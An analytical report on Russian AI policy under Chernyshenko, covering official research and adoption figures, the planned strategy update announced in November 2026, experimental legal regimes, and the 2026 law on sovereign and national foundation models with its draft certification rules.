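The Ministry of Science and Higher Education, one of the ministries Chernyshenko supervises, has published results for the federal AI project that exceeded the plan. Russian researchers published 165 AI articles in leading journals in 2024, against a plan of 90, according to the ministry's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*. Russia's h-index in AI reached 78, against a planned 56, which means that 78 papers have each received at least 78 citations.

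The targets for 2024 were far below what Russia had already achieved in 2023. The h-index that year was 84 in one citation database and 76 in the other, according to the ministry's *В 2023 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили плановые значения*. The ministry also counted 137 leading articles in one of the databases in 2023, well above the 90 planned for 2024. Russian AI research may well have improved, but beating such low targets is weak evidence of it.

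Chernyshenko's own claims have mostly been about the economy. Before the Duma voted on his reappointment in May 2024, he told deputies that the economic effect of AI had already passed 1 trillion roubles, according to TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*. The news site www1.ru, in *Economic Impact of AI Implementation Assessed in Russia* (2024), reported that he also spoke of creating a "regulatory paradise" for AI developers. The site also reported that more than 2,000 Russian companies had introduced AI.

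According to TASS, he said on another occasion that a third of Russian companies were already using AI for professional purposes. Russia has millions of registered companies, so 2,000 is far less than a third of them. The larger claim presumably comes from a survey, perhaps one limited to bigger firms. It could be accurate for the firms surveyed but misleading about the whole economy.

HSE's experts are more cautious about adoption than about future profits. They found that only a relatively small share of enterprises were using AI successfully in their business processes, and they expected mass adoption by around 2035. The low rate of successful use may be compatible with Chernyshenko's claims, since many companies try AI without getting much from it. But the 2035 forecast is hard to reconcile with the strategy, which expects 95% of priority sectors to be highly ready for AI by 2030.

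The Eurasian Development Bank's review helps explain the gap. Russia is one of the bank's founders, and the bank finances the transfer of Russian technology to other member states, so it is not neutral and its less flattering findings are more persuasive. About a third of companies reported a shortage of the data that AI needs, and about a fifth had trouble fitting AI into their operations. The review also cites research by the IT group T1 in which only 9% of companies had all the computing resources they needed, while 51% were still looking for them.

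The review cites an estimate by the ranking firm Smart Ranking that the 150 largest companies earned 1.486 trillion roubles from activities connected with AI in 2024. Yandex, Sber, VK, T-Technologies and Kaspersky took 95% of it. The estimate includes any business connected with AI to some degree, so it probably overstates what AI itself earned. It also cannot be used to check Chernyshenko's figure of 1 trillion roubles, because that figure is a contribution to GDP, not revenue.

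People in the industry are much more optimistic. In one survey that the bank cites, around 90% of technology directors and suppliers thought Russia was above the world average in AI or comparable with the leading countries. The British consultancy Oxford Insights ranked Russia 49th of 195 countries in its 2025 Government AI Readiness Index. The index assesses governments rather than companies, so both could be right, but suppliers are not the best judges of the AI systems they sell.

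Official reports also often use figures for the whole IT industry. According to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS leader participated in a meeting of the State Council Commission* (2026), a speaker at a commission meeting on the Data Economy project in June 2026 cited a 14% rise in the industry's revenue in 2025 as a sign of progress. The same speaker said that systematic adoption of AI in key sectors had begun only that year. Such adoption therefore contributed little to the 2025 growth.

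At AI Journey on 27 November 2026, Chernyshenko said that the research centres had registered "about 30" software solutions in generative AI, large language models, narrow AI and other areas. He added that companies were already using the software. RIA Novosti gave the figure as "more than 30" in its headline.

Thirty solutions is not many, since even if only the first six centres had contributed, it would come to about one per centre per year since 2021. Chernyshenko also did not say where the solutions were registered. Russia's patent office registers computer programs without testing whether they work well or whether anyone needs them, so registration there would prove little beyond a program's existence. The claim that companies use the software is more important and would be easy to support with a list of the programs and the companies using them, but RIA Novosti's report names no programs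 or companies.

### The update announced in November 2026

On 26 November 2026 Putin told the AI Journey conference that AI had reached a new level of independence, and that Russia would have to reorganise its management, industry and social services so that people and autonomous systems could work together. He proposed updating the national AI strategy on this basis and called for a national action plan. The next day Chernyshenko told the conference that "we will be updating" the strategy, and quoted the existing GDP target.

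News reports of both speeches describe a strategy running to 2036, but Putin had approved one running to 2030. Kommersant reported his proposal to update the strategy "to 2036" and noted in the same article that the one he signed in 2019 and updated in 2024 runs to 2030.

The end date had probably not changed before the speech. In April 2026 Putin ordered a national plan to bring AI into every field by 2030, according to a presentation from the research centre FRC CSC (2026). The target Chernyshenko quoted on 27 November is also for 2030.

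Putin's wording probably explains this. Балакирев (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, quotes him as proposing to update the strategy "рассчитанную до 2036 года", or "designed to run to 2036". In Russian, as in English, the phrase could describe either the strategy Russia already has or the one Putin wants. The second reading fits the earlier documents better. It would also align the strategy with his May 2024 decree on national development goals, *О национальных целях развития Российской Федерации на период до 2030 года* (2024), which sets goals for 2030 with an outlook to 2036.

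A later end date would be more realistic if HSE is right that mass adoption will take until about 2035. It would also let officials postpone targets they expect to miss. Putin changed the strategy by decree in 2024 and would need to do so again to extend it. Until he does, the 2030 targets apply. Grigorenko oversaw most of the work towards them from May 2024, and Chernyshenko took it over when he regained the digital portfolio in October 2026.

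## Regulation and domestic models: from experimental regimes to the 2026 law

Russia had no general AI law before 2026. It regulated AI mostly by letting particular companies depart from existing rules while they tested something new.

### Experimental legal regimes

Russia's first experimental regime for AI began in Moscow on 1 July 2020. It was set up for five years and gave companies developing AI in the city easier access to anonymised personal data. On 31 July, Putin signed a national law, No. 258-FZ, creating experimental legal regimes. These regimes, often called regulatory sandboxes, are time-limited permissions to test a digital technology under relaxed rules.

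A company that wants such a regime applies to the Ministry of Economic Development with a draft programme. The draft must identify the rules that prevent the test, propose replacements, and describe the test's location and risks. The ministry consults the relevant regulators, and the government then approves the programme by decree. In financial services, the central bank decides instead. The 2020 law limited a regime to three years, with a possible extension, and prohibited using one to restrict constitutional rights.

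Russian traffic rules, for example, assume that every vehicle has a driver. In October 2022 the government approved an experimental regime for driverless lorries on the M-11, the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. The lorries began running in June 2023, driven by a computer with a test engineer in the cab.

If one of these lorries hits a car, the injured driver can claim from the lorry's operator without proving that the software was defective. Under Russia's Civil Code, whoever operates a "source of increased danger", such as a vehicle, normally has to pay for the harm it causes even if nobody was at fault. The operator can try to recover the money from the developer, but this is much harder because someone then has to explain why the software failed. Amendments that Putin signed in July 2024 require companies testing AI under these regimes to insure their liability, and provide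 for a commission to investigate when AI causes harm.

The government can learn more from a regime like this than from the AI Code of Ethics, because the regime produces a record of journeys, faults and accidents. But a regime is useful only where the law would otherwise forbid something. No Russian law stopped companies from releasing chatbots, so chatbot developers had little reason to apply, and the regimes gave the government little influence over them.

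### Chernyshenko on regulation and risk

The Ministry of Economic Development ran the scheme, so Chernyshenko's role in it is uncertain. In public he has mostly favoured light regulation, and in 2024 he spoke of a "regulatory paradise". But he has also said that the state should regulate AI to protect people and that humans must remain responsible for decisions based on its advice.

At AI Journey on 27 November 2026, he said that AI was unlikely to replace scientists very soon. He added that powerful models working as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, were already substantially changing how scientists search for results. RIA Novosti reported that he called "AI as a co-author of scientific discoveries" the main trend of 2026. A co-author does part of a scientist's job, so even if AI does not replace scientists, a laboratory might keep its senior scientists and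 hire fewer junior ones.

He said much the same about business that day: AI was becoming smarter, more autonomous and, most importantly, cheaper, and companies' growth depended less and less on staff size. Prime quoted him as saying that the cabinet was also trying to hand whole business processes to AI agents, and was doing so "quite successfully".

This is hard to reconcile with human responsibility. Officials can reasonably answer for a decision when they read a recommendation and sign it, but if they hand over an entire process, they may never see the decisions made within it. In the remarks RIA Novosti and Prime reported, Chernyshenko did not explain how officials would supervise the agents or what they would do if one acted outside its instructions.

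### Technological sovereignty and Russian models

Chernyshenko has also supported technological sovereignty. Putin argued for it by saying that Russia should not depend on an external "off switch", Life.ru reported. A ministry that built its services on an American model could suddenly lose them, since many Western technology companies stopped selling to Russia in 2022 and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there.

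The main Russian alternatives are Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's models, which depend on foreign work to different degrees. Yandex disclosed in 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This saved a great deal of computing, but Yandex would probably have used its own base model if it had a clearly better one. Sber says it trained GigaChat 3, released later in 2025, from scratch, although the model's design closely follows that of China's DeepSeek.

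Smaller firms rely on foreign models even more. The law firm Denuo notes in *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Russian businesses now frequently build their products around open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. This gives them partial sovereignty. Alibaba cannot switch off a copy a Russian company has already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new versions, and the copy would soon be out of date.

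Chips are a more serious weakness. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia in February 2022, and Nvidia, whose chips train most large models, stopped selling there soon afterwards. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also stopped making chips for Russian designers. Russian companies can still buy chips through intermediaries abroad, but they pay more and cannot count on large deliveries. Even a model that Russian engineers train from scratch in Russia therefore probably runs on American-designed hardware.

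### How the bill shrank

The Ministry of Digital Development published its first draft of an AI law on 18 March 2026. It covered the whole cycle of developing, introducing and using AI systems in Russia, according to BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026). It also contained rules on cross-border AI, liability, copyright in works made with AI, and a category of "trusted" models.

Most of this was gone by June. ServerNews's *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ в России кардинально сократили и упростили* (2026) describes a bill of 13 pages and 13 articles that dealt only with large foundation models. Grigorenko attributed the changes to proposals from business, according to *Правкомиссия одобрила законопроект о поддержке искусственного интеллекта* (2026) in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper. The paper described the result as a move from strict regulation of the whole industry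 to support for domestic AI.

A presidential council on civil legislation also criticized the first draft, finding that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. Denuo attributes the cuts to the council. The government also had a technical reason to drop "trusted" models, which it had intended for critical infrastructure such as power grids. Two security agencies, the FSB and the export-control service FSTEC, already set requirements for software used there.

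The State Duma then held all three readings within two days, according to CNews, and passed the bill on 8 July. The upper house approved it on 17 July, and Putin signed it on 26 July as Law No. 243-FZ. This happened under Grigorenko's supervision, three months before Chernyshenko took over AI policy.

Natalya Kasperskaya, the InfoWatch president who had expected the AI Code of Ethics to remove some of AI's risks, objected to the law. She said its adoption one week after submission was unprecedented for the IT industry. In Business FM's *Касперская: непонятно, зачем нужен закон об ИИ в его нынешнем виде* (2026), she said that the law was originally meant to contain the risks of neural networks but now only prescribed their use.

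### What the law covers

The signed law still covers only models with at least one billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, as Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) confirms. A model must also serve as a basis for other software and be suitable for many different tasks, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). Denuo observes that businesses already use models with three billion parameters or more, so the low threshold excludes few of the language models that matter commercially.

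The requirement that a model be general-purpose excludes much more. The law does not cover computer vision, recommendation systems or traditional machine learning, whatever harm they might do. The facial recognition companies that signed the AI Code of Ethics would have no new duties for their specialised systems, and neither would a bank that used a conventional model to decide who gets a loan.

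### Sovereign and national models

The law creates two statuses for large foundation models. A sovereign model is one that a Russian legal entity develops and fully controls, using only domestic components and Russian data centres. A national model also has a Russian developer but may include foreign open-source components, even an entire foreign model if its licence is open.

| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
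|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian-controlled legal entity | Russian-controlled legal entity |
| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed under an open licence |
| Control | Over the model's characteristics at every stage | Over its "essential characteristics" |
| Training | Developer must be able to reproduce all of it | No requirement to reproduce all of it |
| Data centres | In Russia, with a Russian owner | In Russia, with a Russian owner |
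| Russian law and values | Official confirmation needed | Official confirmation needed |

A developer counts as Russian if the Russian state, or Russian citizens without another nationality, control more than half of its votes. Denuo points out that this allows a joint venture with a foreign minority partner. The condition on reproducing the training is stricter. A developer that starts from Qwen cannot repeat Alibaba's training, so its model cannot qualify as sovereign however much the developer changes it.

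None of these conditions concerns where the chips were made. This is realistic, since a ban on foreign chips would probably leave Russia without any sovereign models, but a "sovereign" model can still depend on hardware that Russia struggles to import.

Both kinds of model must also conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", which Putin listed in a November 2022 decree. They include patriotism, service to the fatherland, a strong family, mercy, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Grigorenko said the government wanted to "give Russian AI its own color". A developer can't check whether a chatbot conforms to these values the way it can check whether its data centre is in Russia, and officials who dislike a model's political answers could easily use the condition to reject it.

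In return, developers can receive financial and other support from the state and easier access to its data. The most valuable benefit could be a protected market, since the government may decide where only sovereign or national models are allowed, beginning with sensitive areas such as state information systems. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that foreign models otherwise remain legal.

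Developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation. Pepeliaev Group notes that these duties do not apply to every developer of a large foundation model. A company that seeks neither status can therefore offer an equally powerful model to the public with fewer obligations. This supports Kasperskaya's criticism, because the risk to users does not depend on whether the developer wanted state support.

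Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in October that experts had published a separate draft law on the safe use of AI. The draft includes requirements for producers and operators and rules on who is responsible for a neural network's mistakes. If parliament adopted a similar law, that would restore part of what the government removed in June.

### Copyright, labelling and the start dates

Developers of sovereign and national models may train them on copyrighted works without the owners' consent. They must either have a lawful copy or use works that are publicly available without technical barriers, so they cannot bypass a paywall. The law does not mention payment, and Denuo assumes that developers will not have to pay the owners. Developers still need a legal basis under personal data law to use personal data found in the same public sources.

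The law firms agree that users have a right to label AI-generated audio and images but are not required to do so. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) describes the labels as compulsory, but the law firms examined the provision in more detail. Model providers and social platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must make it possible to add a warning. Someone who makes a deepfake to deceive people is unlikely to use the option.

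The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on sovereign and national models, copyright and labelling start on 1 March 2027. The law provides for liability, but the authorities have not yet set specific penalties, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

If the government reserves a sector for sovereign and national models, existing systems there can continue until 1 September 2032, provided that they process and store their data in Russia. The firms describe the scope of this exemption differently. According to sl.legal, it protects models already in use in the sector on 1 March 2027, whereas Thotahewage and Tarasenko say it covers systems built on models "created or in operation" by that date. This broader wording could protect a model that a developer had finished but not yet sold.

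### A worked example: selling an adapted Qwen to a ministry

A Russian firm might download a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, train it further on Russian administrative documents and try to sell it to a ministry for drafting replies to citizens. The model would be well above the threshold, and the firm would count as its developer because the law treats modifying a model as development.

The firm first needs to know whether the government has reserved that kind of ministry system for sovereign and national models. If it has not, the firm needs neither status but must still follow the ordinary rules on state purchasing and personal data. If it has, the firm can apply only for national status. It must show that it is under Russian control, that Qwen's licence is open and that Russian-owned data centres in Russia will handle the ministry's requests.

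The hardest condition to meet is control over the model's essential characteristics. Pepeliaev Group gives the model's structure, software and configurable parameters as examples, and leaves the exact list to the government. Further training changes the parameters, but the structure would still be Alibaba's. The advertising trade site Sostav reported in August that only developers with full control over a model's key components would qualify (*Правительство определило требования к национальным ИИ-моделям*, 2026). A firm that only added a Russian interface and a few thousand training examples would probably fail, while one that could retrain and alter the model without Alibaba's help would have a better case.

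Timing could matter as much as engineering. If the ministry has the model running before 1 March 2027 and keeps the data in Russia, it can probably use the model until September 2032 even if the model lacks national status. The exemption therefore gives both sides a reason to complete the purchase quickly.

### The draft rules of November 2026

On 27 November 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development published draft rules for implementing the law. Officials had discussed them with leading technology companies at the Digital Economy organisation in August, and by October the ministry was preparing six decrees, so most of the work took place under Grigorenko. Chernyshenko now supervises the ministry and will be responsible for the final version.

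Under the draft, a developer would test its own model and then apply to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The developer would have to describe the model's algorithms, components, training and computing infrastructure. The institute would receive unlimited access to the model and could send it any number of questions on any subject, according to Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026). If the institute found that the model complied with Russian law and traditional values, the government's commission on digital development would decide whether to grant the status. The ministry would then add the model to a register.

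Chernyshenko is deputy chair of that commission, so he would take part in decisions on individual models as well as in making the rules. The institute also has a tie to the government, since it hosts one of the AI research centres that the government funds. Even an impartial tester could not prove that a language model will always comply, however many questions it asked, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and small changes in wording can alter its response.

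The draft would let developers train models on state data, except for personal data and legally protected secrets. Developers could use existing datasets and request missing ones. A firm like the one in the example might benefit greatly, because administrative records are hard to obtain elsewhere.

The ministry estimates that developers will spend 498 million roubles over six years on applications, correcting faults, providing access and disputing results. It estimates that 1,490 developers might be affected. If they all shared the cost equally, each would pay about 334,000 roubles over the six years, which is small for a company that trains large models.

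The computing requirement is a much greater obstacle. Each cluster a developer uses would need at least 1 exaflop of computing power for a national model and 4 exaflops for a sovereign one. The national AI strategy aims for only 1 exaflop from all Russian supercomputers combined by 2030, so the ministry is presumably measuring performance at the lower precision common in AI work. Even at that precision, Yandex's Chervonenkis, the most powerful Russian supercomputer in the international rankings of 2021, provides only about half an exaflop from its 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, an eighth of what a sovereign model would require. Yandex and Sber may have larger clusters by now, but few other Russian companies could build one while export restrictions last.

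An expert interviewed by Business FM warned that the draft could slow the development of Russian models by burdening companies with bureaucracy. When it issued the draft rules, the ministry said they would make AI services safer and create the conditions for domestic technology to develop. The safety claim is weak for the many people who use models without either status. The ministry can reply to the concern about bureaucracy that it wrote the drafts with industry representatives and has opened them to public comment. But the leading companies that took part in the August discussions are also the most likely to have the computing power the draft requires.
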